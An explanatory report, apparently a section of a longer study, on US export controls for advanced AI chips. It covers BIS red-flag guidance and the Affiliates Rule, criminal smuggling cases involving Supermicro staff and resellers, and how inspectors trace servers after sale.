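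BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts (MW) of servers with advanced chips, because a site of this size could provide enough computing power to train AI models for companies in restricted countries.

### Resolving a red flag

A seller may generally accept a customer's statements without checking them, unless there is a red flag or a particular rule requires more. A red flag obliges the seller to inquire. In the example above, the distributor could ask the buyer why the invoice is going to Shenzhen, then ask the data centre in Kuala Lumpur to confirm the buyer's lease. If the explanation holds up, the distributor should record it and can go ahead. If doubts remain, it should refuse the order or apply to BIS for a licence.

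If a buyer's signed statement is doubtful, a second one from the same buyer adds little. BIS suggests using site visits or independent auditors to confirm a data centre's claims. It also treats a customer's refusal to confirm something in writing as a possible red flag in itself.

The November 2026 rule requires more from companies that sell to foreign data centres. They should keep records of how a data centre checks its own customers, including whether restricted-country companies own or control those customers. Lawyers differ on what follows if a data centre does not provide enough information. The National Law Review describes this as a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping, while WilmerHale read the rule as presuming that the seller knows of a violation. Shipping without an answer is dangerous under either reading, but the first lets the seller look for the answer elsewhere,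 while the second may leave it to prove that it did not know.

WilmerHale points out that even a permitted customer of the data centre can be a problem if it uses the computing power to train or provide models for a company in a restricted country.

### Licence requirements by letter

Under several parts of the EAR, BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by informing it that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. The company must then obtain a licence for the specified items and customers or destinations, even if the ordinary rules would not require one.

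Nvidia received such a notice in April 2025 for its H20 chips. A letter works quickly and lets BIS act on intelligence it doesn't want to publish. But it binds only the company that receives it, so another supplier may be free to make the same sale until BIS notifies that supplier too or changes the general rules.

The November 2026 rule extends this power to data centres. BIS can tell a supplier that particular items risk being used in, or diverted to, a data centre that provides too much computing power to restricted-country companies. The supplier then needs a licence, whatever it had learned about the customer. According to WilmerHale, BIS can write to individual companies or notify everyone by amending the EAR.

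### Companies owned by listed parties

Historically, BIS's restrictions on a listed company did not automatically cover a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50%.

BIS adds the stakes of different listed parties together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of one listed party with 30% of a company and another with 20%, which together reach the 50% threshold. The rule also applies through layers of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a distributor, the rule covers the distributor. The listed company's economic share is only 30%, but the holding company is itself covered, so its whole stake counts.

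The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a company that is 49% owned by a listed party falls outside it even if that party appoints most of the directors. BIS still advises caution in such cases. The rule also excludes US companies. If a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company, even if they come from the owner with the smallest stake. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) calls this the rule of most restrictiveness.

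The Affiliates Rule also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29. If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot tell how much, it must investigate further or apply for a licence. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters, banks and freight forwarders cannot comply without tracing a foreign end user's ownership to its ultimate owners. Company registers in some countries make this difficult, and owners can hold shares through nominees.

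The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on its rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that the rule has not changed and will return then unless BIS acts again. Companies have to prepare for a rule whose return depends largely on trade negotiations.

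It is less clear whether Red Flag 29 applies in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says it does. But it also lists the part of the EAR that contains the red flags among the parts the suspension amended, which makes this reading doubtful. Sellers of AI chips have reason to trace ownership anyway, because the headquarters control already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For these sellers, the Affiliates Rule would add the most to existing controls where the listed owner is outside the restricted countries, or where a listed Chinese company owns half of a joint venture without being its ultimate parent.

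### OBON's 100 megawatts

An order from Thailand shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as a red flag. Bloomberg reported that OBON, a company in Bangkok, bought about $2.5 billion of servers that would need about 100 MW of data-centre capacity. MGR Online's *Siam.AI Cloud คือใคร?* describes OBON as a small company whose stated business was wholesaling internet-connected devices. The purchases made OBON Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in 2024 and 2025.

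The power requirement can be estimated from the value of the order. A server with Nvidia's B200 chips sells for about $489,000 on the black market in China. PC Gamer reported a 50% markup, which implies a US price of about $326,000. The Taiwanese smuggling case gives a higher estimate, because its 74 servers with newer chips were worth nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each.

Assume that each server draws 14 kilowatts at full load, close to Nvidia's specification for its own eight-GPU B200 system. Assume also that cooling and other equipment add 30%. The calculation is then:

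Power = (value of order ÷ price per server) × power per server × 1.3

| Price per server | Servers | Power for the servers alone | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $326,000 | about 7,700 | 107 MW | 140 MW |
| $540,000 | about 4,600 | 65 MW | 84 MW |

Bloomberg's figure is well within these estimates. The result would change if OBON had bought older models or spent part of the money on networking equipment, but it would still be many times BIS's 10 MW threshold for extra scrutiny.

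Thailand's data-centre capacity was only a few hundred megawatts, according to the Bloomberg report that Dent summarises. If that means 300 to 400 MW, OBON's servers would have needed a quarter to a third of it. Most of this space would already have had tenants, and older data centres often lack the cooling for dense racks of AI servers. OBON's order was also about 8 to 13 times as large as the one planned for a site near Bangkok, which would have 587 servers according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*.

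US officials considered the mismatch a red flag that Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plan to grow is not a red flag. Nvidia has a point, because every new cloud company orders hardware before it has many customers and may build or lease data centres while waiting for delivery. Thailand's existing capacity does not limit what a company could build there.

A seller can check a buyer's growth plans against evidence such as leases, building permits, electricity contracts and the names of the buyer's customers. Delivery schedules are especially useful. If thousands of servers arrive before a data centre has the power to run them, the buyer needs to explain where they are. Under BIS's guidance, sellers should check whether a data centre has the infrastructure, and a plan to build it does not show that it does.

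Two points complicate the case against Nvidia. Supermicro sold the servers, so it had the most direct duty to question OBON. Some of the orders may also predate the May 2025 guidance, although the EAR's general red flags already included products that do not fit the buyer's business. But The Business Times reports that Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen in spring 2025 that the company prevented smuggling partly by checking that customers had the power to run their chips. If Nvidia applied that check to OBON, there should be a record of the result.

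Bloomberg has also reported that OBON was a channel for Nvidia chips to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. That allegation bears on the Supermicro prosecution, but it doesn't determine whether the seller should have asked questions about the order, since an order can raise red flags even if the customer turns out to be honest.

### Suppliers' own checks

The US government relies on companies to investigate each other. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its products had reached China over the previous year. Nvidia then asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to The Information. A supplier can ask for such checks without proving a violation, and can refuse to sell more chips to a partner that does not cooperate.

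By 2026, sellers' checks on their customers included certificates and site visits. Nvidia requires buyers of high-end servers to state how and where they will use the servers and to accept in-person inspections. Taiwanese prosecutors describe a rule requiring company staff to visit any customer whose order exceeds eight high-end servers.

The Taiwanese case, in which prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, shows how such checks could fail. According to ETV Bharat, prosecutors allege that 50 of the 74 servers went through Indonesia. They call an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and also charged two former Supermicro employees. If the allegations are true, a site visit offered little protection because people inside the suppliers helped the smugglers. One batch of eight servers went through Japan. Eight is the largest order that would not have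 required a visit, though this may be a coincidence.

Even before the charges, Nvidia and Supermicro had each stressed the other's role in compliance. In May 2026, after the first arrests in Taiwan, Jensen Huang urged Supermicro to improve and said it "has to run their own company". Supermicro replied that it already checked customers before and after shipment, in line with Nvidia's requirements. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia CEO Urges Super Micro To Tighten Up On Compliance* notes that Huang rarely comments on his partners' compliance.

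Nvidia then reportedly tightened its server checks further in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). In late November it announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and a vice-president for national security. It also plans to make buyers outside the United States use software that locates their servers.

About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work in the team that oversees compliance with export law. Since 2022 the company has spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team, according to the New York Times investigation in The Business Times. Headcount is an imperfect measure because integrators and outside auditors do some of the work. Nvidia's hardware kept reaching Megaspeed even after Nvidia had put that company on its own block list, so a lack of information was not the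 only problem.

### Who has the information, and who wants to check?

A distributor usually knows the buyer best, but has the most direct reason not to ask questions. At the prices above, a distributor that sends a $326,000 server to China for $489,000 earns an extra $163,000. Epoch AI's rough guess is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light. If BIS caught that share of these sales and always imposed the maximum civil penalty, twice the sale price, the penalty would average about $245,000 per sale (0.25 × 2 × $489,000), more than the distributor's extra earnings. If BIS collected less than two-thirds of the maximum, smuggling would be profitable again. A shell company with no assets can also close before BIS collects anything, so the threat of prison probably matters more than fines to the people who run it.

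Integrators and Nvidia have more to lose because they have long-term businesses in the United States, and a ban on dealing in US technology would ruin them. They also see orders from many customers, so they can compare an unusual order with the rest. But a large sale brings in revenue immediately, and refusing it may send the customer to a competitor. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group, a technology research firm, told the Times that Nvidia made its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should state exactly what they want.

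The November 2026 rule changes these incentives by making it riskier for a seller not to know. Asking also puts a seller at less of a disadvantage against competitors, since every supplier of covered hardware has to question the same data centre. But the rule does not give sellers access to a data centre's customer records, and a customer may answer falsely.

BIS has no sales to protect and can compare information from several companies, but it depends on those companies to provide it. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* reports that from late 2025 BIS staff had to send requests to Nvidia through Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler or get his approval. People familiar with the matter said no other chipmaker had this arrangement. BIS told Bloomberg, the newspaper's source, that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

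## What have the criminal cases against resellers and server-company staff established?

US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, several brokers and the owners of small hardware companies with sending restricted chips to China or trying to. At least three defendants have pleaded guilty: Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Supermicro case, and, in a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global. The other charges described here, including those against the co-founder, are allegations.

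| Case | Defendants and their role | Alleged route to China | Nvidia chips | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (New York) | Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder and director; Ruei-Tsang Chang, manager in Taiwan; Ting-Wei Sun, outside broker | From the US through Taiwan to a buyer in Southeast Asia | H100, H200, B200 | Sun: guilty plea, October 2026. Liaw: not guilty plea. Chang: at large |
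| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global; Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who ran technology companies | From US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | H100, H200 | Hsu and Hao Global: guilty pleas, October 2025. Yuan and Gong: in custody, December 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (Florida) | Brian Raymond, distributor; Hon Ning Ho, who controlled the buyer; Cham Li and one other | Through Thailand and Malaysia | A100, H100, H200 | Charges and arrests, November 2025 |
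| Zheng, Kelly and English (Georgia) | Three men ordering in the names of Thai companies | Through Thailand, but the orders failed | Not named | Charges and arrests, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer (California) | Greg Lui, reseller | Through Malaysia and Singapore | A100, H100 | Indictment in September 2026, arrest in October |

### The case against Liaw, Chang and Sun

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the largest case on 19 March 2026. Liaw, known as Wally, helped found Supermicro in 1993. When prosecutors announced the charges, he was its senior vice-president for business development and a board member. Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Sun worked with them as an outside broker, and prosecutors called him a "fixer".

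The alleged scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the user of the servers. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* calls it Company-1. Liaw and Chang, who dealt with brokers for Chinese customers, allegedly directed Company-1's executives to order servers from Supermicro. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they left for China. To get Supermicro's internal approval for the orders, the defendants and Company-1 allegedly prepared false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence to send the servers to China.

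The scheme began around October 2023 and involved servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, which was one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned in that period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). At least $510 million of servers allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

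The Justice Department headquarters' version of the announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers". At $326,000 to $540,000 each, the price range used above for OBON's order, $510 million would buy about 940 to 1,560 servers, and $2.5 billion would buy several thousand. The official's phrase therefore fits the $510 million figure better.

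Prosecutors have not named Company-1 in their announcements. The $2.5 billion figure matches Bloomberg's reporting on OBON's purchases, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes the buyer as a Thai company that passed the servers to Alibaba. Alibaba denies receiving them. The indictment does not charge Company-1's executives or anyone at Alibaba.

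### The dummy servers

In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance staff audited a warehouse where Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers it had bought. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place. *Co-founder of tech company charged* (Scannell, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away from the warehouse, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and Sun supplied him with photographs and videos of the staged servers.

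The Commerce Department also sent an officer to inspect the purchases. In December 2025 Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for that visit and put serial-number stickers on them, while surveillance cameras recorded their work. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the officer about servers that had left long before.

If the allegations are true, the defendants expected both a company audit and a government inspection to consist mostly of looking at boxes and labels. The company audit came after the alleged shipments that spring, so even a perfect audit would have found any diversion too late to prevent it, but it could have stopped later sales to the same customer.

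### What Sun's plea settles

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the country, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three charges, which carry maximum sentences of 20, five and five years respectively.

A conspiracy requires at least two people, so Sun's plea establishes that he had a partner, but not that the partner was Liaw. A jury in a US court may not treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof of another's guilt, although Sun could testify about what he saw. The plea also does not establish how many of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, because a conspiracy conviction requires proof of an unlawful agreement, not of the quantity shipped.

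Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The parties have not disclosed whether he agreed to cooperate. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, after Liaw's expected trial. Courts often wait to sentence a defendant who will testify, so the date is consistent with cooperation, but it could have other causes.

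Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reported in August that his trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer told the court that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro and argued that the documents could be material to his defence. In October, Tom's Hardware still gave the trial date as 2 November, but March is more likely to be right because Gerut describes the postponement and the reason for it. Chang has not appeared in court.

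### Supermicro's position

Supermicro is not a defendant, as it stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), published the day prosecutors announced the charges. The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Five days later, in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Liang (2026) called Supermicro a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team and the federal authorities. Prosecutors also say the compliance team was deceived, but they have not cleared the company.

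The independent directors then investigated with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. They examined the transactions in the indictment and transactions with a selection of other customers. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that the directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme, and had not found that the company directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties. Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct.

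These findings are worded narrowly. "Current" excludes Liaw, who had been on the board. "Directly" and "known" exclude sales through a front company, the only kind prosecutors allege. The company's summary also doesn't address whether its managers had reason to believe that Company-1 was a front, which would count as knowledge under the EAR.

This was also the company's second internal investigation in less than two years, according to The National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues*. The first, which began in 2024 after Supermicro's auditor EY resigned, covered 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the controls. Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was running at the time. Eleven transactions are a small sample for a company of Supermicro's size, and a paperwork review would not easily detect a false end user whose documents were in order.

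Government inquiries continue. Supermicro disclosed in its annual report, as summarised in STL.News' *Super Micro Faces New Shareholder Investigation* (2026), that the grand-jury subpoena covers its compliance programme and internal controls as well as the three defendants. A subpoena obliges a company to hand over evidence but does not accuse it of wrongdoing. The Commerce Department's Office of Export Enforcement, the part of BIS that investigates violations, has also sent requests about customers and planned transactions, some of which remain open. Supermicro says nobody has told it that it is a target of these inquiries.

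### Operation Gatekeeper

Hao Global, charged in the Texas investigation, is the only company among the defendants in these five cases. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, and the Justice Department announced the pleas that December in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing scheduled for 18 February 2026, and Hao Global faced probation and a fine of up to twice the gross gain.

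Prosecutors also charged two men, Yuan and Gong, who allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Yuan ran the US subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing, and Gong owned a technology company in New York. Gong's alleged partners bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else, and claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

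Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After the authorities detained a shipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. Yuan is charged with conspiring to violate the export control law, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle, which carries a maximum of 10 years.

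A domestic sale of chips needs no export licence, so a seller who believes the customer is American has less reason to ask about ownership or end use. In this case the false paperwork had served its purpose before the goods left the country.

### The Florida and Georgia cases

The seller in the Florida case was Bitworks, an AI hardware distributor in Huntsville, Alabama, that Raymond founded. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Bitworks legally acquired A100, H100 and H200 chips and 10 Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers, then sold them to Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Ho controlled. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) describes the alleged route through Thailand and Malaysia and the arrest of Li, a Chinese national living in California.

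Prosecutors traced $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. At the retail prices Tom's Hardware gives, $20,000 to $50,000 a chip, that would buy about 80 to 190 chips. The case is therefore far smaller than the Supermicro allegations. It still matters for distributors because buying lawfully from a supplier did not protect Raymond from prosecution over what happened to the chips afterward. An order for supercomputers from a company whose name suggests real estate, such as Janford Realtor, should also prompt questions.

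The Georgia case concerns servers that never shipped. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta allegedly used Thai companies as the purported buyers. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that none of the servers would go to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

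The order then came up for a compliance review. English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails, and the seller replied that Zheng's company was in China. The seller also found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February the chip designer tried but failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale did not go through. English tried again in April, ordering 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, but that order also failed.

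If the allegations are true, English's signed certificate provided no assurance. The suppliers' own inquiries stopped the sale. According to The Daily Signal, the complaint states that Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement. Supermicro was therefore helping to expose one alleged scheme while, prosecutors claim, its co-founder was running another. Its checks caught a clumsy outsider, but the alleged organisers in the larger case worked inside the company and knew what its auditors would look for.

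The Georgia complaint also contains an unusual amount of evidence of intent. Kelly's draft message inviting others to join the business mentioned customers in China. Zheng told him to remove the references because they would draw the government's attention to a violation of the embargo. Messages like these help prosecutors prove wilfulness, which shipping records alone rarely establish.

### Earthmade Computer

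A grand jury in California indicted Greg Lui on 29 September 2026, and he was arrested two days later. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, which carry a combined maximum sentence of 50 years, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling*.

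Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui bought more than $300 million of controlled servers, told suppliers that they were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight forwarders send them on to China. In one alleged example, he bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and a packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

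That email could be strong evidence because it connects a particular purchase to a particular diversion. The buyer's identity is less clear. The Los Angeles Times describes the servers as sold to the Chinese government, while Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, mentions only a buyer based in China. Kovar adds that the Justice Department did not name the servers' manufacturer.

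### What each sum measures

The table lists the sums that appear in the charges and announcements.

| Sum | Case | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | Supermicro | All of Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 |
| At least $510 million | Supermicro | Servers allegedly sent on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 |
| At least $160 million | Gatekeeper | Chips exported, plus attempted exports |
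| More than $50 million | Gatekeeper | Money wired from China to Hsu and Hao Global |
| More than $50 million | Gatekeeper | Nvidia hardware and cash that the authorities seized |
| $3.89 million | Florida | Wire transfers from China |
| $170 million | Georgia | An order that the seller never completed |
| More than $20 million | Georgia | Part payment for that order |
| More than $300 million | Earthmade | Servers allegedly smuggled to China |
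| More than $176 million | Earthmade | Payments from two Malaysian shipping companies, January to October 2024 |

Adding the most prominent figure from each case gives about $3.1 billion. But only two of those figures, $510 million and $300 million, are prosecutors' valuations of servers they say went to China. Together they total about $810 million, and an unstated part of the $160 million in the Texas case would add to that. The true total could be much higher, since prosecutors allege that Company-1's other orders were also part of the scheme.

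The Texas case involves two sums of more than $50 million that are easy to confuse. Chinese buyers sent the first to pay for chips. The government took the second from the wider network, so it reflects the success of the government's operation, not the size of Hsu's business.

### What the cases have in common

In every case, an intermediary stood between the supplier and the alleged Chinese customer. In at least four, someone also named a false end user. For most of this period, a sale to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand generally needed no licence, so a convincing local end user meant that BIS never received an application to examine.

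Four of the five cases involve Southeast Asia. In the fifth, in Texas, the alleged conspirators prepared chips in US warehouses and shipped them under false descriptions. A licence requirement for hub countries would have made the other four schemes harder, but would have done little against a shipment that the exporter declared as ordinary computer parts.

The cases also took very different lengths of time to reach court. Hsu pleaded guilty five months after his last shipments. Lui was indicted about two years after the conduct described in the indictment, and the Georgia charges came more than two years after the suppliers became suspicious. A period without new charges is therefore weak evidence that smuggling has stopped.

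A count attributed to the US government includes 17 defendants in six investigations. The defendants in the five cases described here are 14 individuals and one company, Hao Global. The other two may be Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whom prosecutors in Los Angeles charged in August 2025 over exports by their small California company, ALX Solutions. Adding their case would match both totals, which makes the count plausible but does not prove that the government counted the same people.

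### Why prosecutors charge individuals more often than large companies

Under US law, prosecutors can charge a company with a crime that its employees committed in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if its top managers knew nothing about it. Liaw and Chang allegedly used their positions to sell Supermicro's servers, and Supermicro received the revenue. If prosecutors could prove the charges against the two men, they could therefore probably make a case against the company too, but they have so far chosen not to bring one.

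Evidence partly explains why prosecutors might charge a large manufacturer's staff but not the company. Export crimes require wilfulness, and the best proof of it is usually a message in which someone acknowledges that the sale is illegal. At a small dealer, the person who wrote it is often the owner, so convicting him and convicting the company take nearly the same evidence, as with Hsu and Hao Global. At a large manufacturer, a compliance team may have honestly tried to stop what the sales staff were doing. Prosecutors in New York have built their case on the claim that the defendants lied to that team, and charging the company as well would make the case harder to explain to a jury.

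Prosecutors also rely on large companies for information. Nvidia and Supermicro reported the suspected scheme in Georgia. After Lui's arrest, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company's work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. The Justice Department's policy is to reward companies that report violations and cooperate, often by declining to prosecute them. However, this can let a company keep the profits from years of careless sales if it cooperates once investigators arrive.

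A criminal conviction could also harm people who had no part in the crime, particularly if an export ban followed. Supermicro's shares fell by about a third on the first trading day after prosecutors announced the charges, although the company was not a defendant.

The list of defendants partly reflects whom US agents can arrest. Nearly all the defendants were in the United States. Chang, who worked in Taiwan, remains at large, and the alleged buyers in China are mostly unnamed. The prosecutions may therefore exaggerate the role of small American dealers in the trade.

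Criminal cases are also a poor guide to how often large companies are penalised, because BIS can impose civil penalties instead. In April 2023 Seagate, which makes hard drives, agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without licences. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Neither company is a distributor, server integrator or cloud provider, and neither case concerned AI chips. But the cases show that the US government does penalise large technology companies for export violations, sometimes with criminal charges.

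A civil case against Supermicro remains possible. The company has warned investors that the Office of Export Enforcement could seek penalties or require changes to its compliance programme if it became a target. The maximum penalty is twice the transaction value, which would exceed $1 billion for the $510 million of servers alone if BIS could show that Supermicro was responsible for those shipments. Settlements are usually well below the maximum, and the company would argue that its staff had deceived it.

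In July 2026 a federal judge in California consolidated three lawsuits that shareholders had filed after the indictment. The suits allege, among other things, that Supermicro did not adequately warn investors of its export-control problems. To recover losses, the shareholders will have to show that the company misled them, but they do not need to prove that it wilfully broke the EAR.

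## How do inspectors and investigators trace hardware after it is sold?

To prove that someone diverted a server, investigators have to connect a particular machine or shipment to a sale and then show where it went. They mostly use methods that work for any kind of goods and need no change to the chip.

| Method | Who can use it | When it works | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
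| End-use check | BIS, with the host government's consent | Before BIS grants a licence, or after delivery | Whether the servers are at the stated address that day | The buyer stages fake servers, or moves real ones later |
| Serial-number match | Anyone who has both the number and the sales record | Whenever a server turns up | That a label belongs to a known sale | Someone copies or moves the label |
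| Records demand | BIS and prosecutors, mainly against companies with a US presence | From the first order, while the records last | Who bought what, and what the seller knew | The trail ends at a buyer who lies or is out of reach |
| Trade data | Customs officers and researchers | At the border, or months later | Suspicious shipments and unusual trade flows | The exporter misdescribes the goods |
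| Hidden tracker | US law enforcement | In transit | Where the package went | Smugglers find it or repack the goods |
| Informant | Anyone can come forward | At any time, even before shipment | The real customer and the parties' intent | The informant is mistaken, afraid or biased |

### End-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes two kinds of end-use check. Before deciding on a licence application, it may make a pre-licence check to find out whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification is meant to confirm that delivered goods are at the location given in the paperwork. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, of which only 54 were pre-licence checks. Most sales of AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence at the time, so BIS could look for the servers only after they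 had shipped.

To check on the 40 servers that the distributor in Singapore sold to a company in Kuala Lumpur, a BIS officer first gets the list of serial numbers from the distributor. The officer then asks the Malaysian authorities for permission to visit and arranges a date with the buyer. At the data centre, the officer compares the servers with the list and asks who uses them.

The officer needs permission because US officials have no power to enter a building in Malaysia. BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025 with Singaporean law enforcement. If the host government or the buyer blocks a visit, BIS can only respond from outside the country. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, told a Senate committee that an incomplete check can put a company on the Unverified List. Sellers then can't use licence exceptions for that company and have to keep more records. The listing makes future purchases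 harder, but it doesn't recover the 40 servers. Governments now have more reason to cooperate, because BIS warned in the November 2026 rule that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

Arranging the visit also gives the buyer notice. A few days may be enough to borrow servers from another company or to set up dummy servers, which prosecutors say happened in the Supermicro case. An unannounced visit would be harder to prepare for, but it generally requires local police or regulators who have the power to enter and are willing to use it.

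At a large site, the officer cannot examine every machine. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Suppose that a fraction p of the servers are fake and the officer tests n of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one fake is approximately:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If half the servers are fake, testing four gives a 94% chance of finding a fake. Reaching a 90% chance takes 22 tests if a tenth are fake, and about 230 if one in a hundred is. A small sample is therefore likely to expose a wholesale swap but likely to miss the removal of a few machines.

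The formula holds only if the officer chooses the servers and the test can tell a real one from a fake. If the buyer chooses which rack to open, even a large sample may contain only real servers. A larger sample also doesn't help if the officer only reads a sticker, because every dummy may have the right sticker. A better test is to switch the server on and have its chips run a calculation that a replica could not complete. This takes longer, and a data centre may object to interrupting a customer's work.

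Even a thorough check covers only one day. An officer may find genuine servers in June that are gone by July, so BIS would have to return or require the buyer to keep proving that it still has them.

### What a serial number proves

Manufacturers give each server a serial number and record which customer bought it. Bloomberg used such numbers to connect 22 Dell servers in Shanghai to a sale in Singapore. Few other kinds of evidence link an individual machine to an individual sale. Governments can use serial numbers this way, and so can journalists if someone gives them access to the sales record.

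But labels are easy to copy. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* describes a report that some Supermicro customers copied their servers' serial numbers onto other machines. Some smugglers also changed the numbers in the servers' operating systems, which would fool an inspector who relied on the number on the screen. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*, workers in the alleged Supermicro scheme moved the labels from the real servers to the dummies.

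If all 40 labels in Kuala Lumpur match the seller's list, the officer knows only that the correct labels are in the building. The labelled machines could be replicas, or the original servers after a technician has removed the GPUs, which account for most of the value. Data-centre GPUs have their own serial numbers, and comparing those as well makes deception harder, but it doesn't show who is using the servers.

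A match in China is good evidence that a server from a known sale reached the site, since a smuggler has little reason to put a genuine foreign customer's number on a machine there. It does not show who moved the server, when, or whether the original seller knew about the plan.

### Demands for sales records

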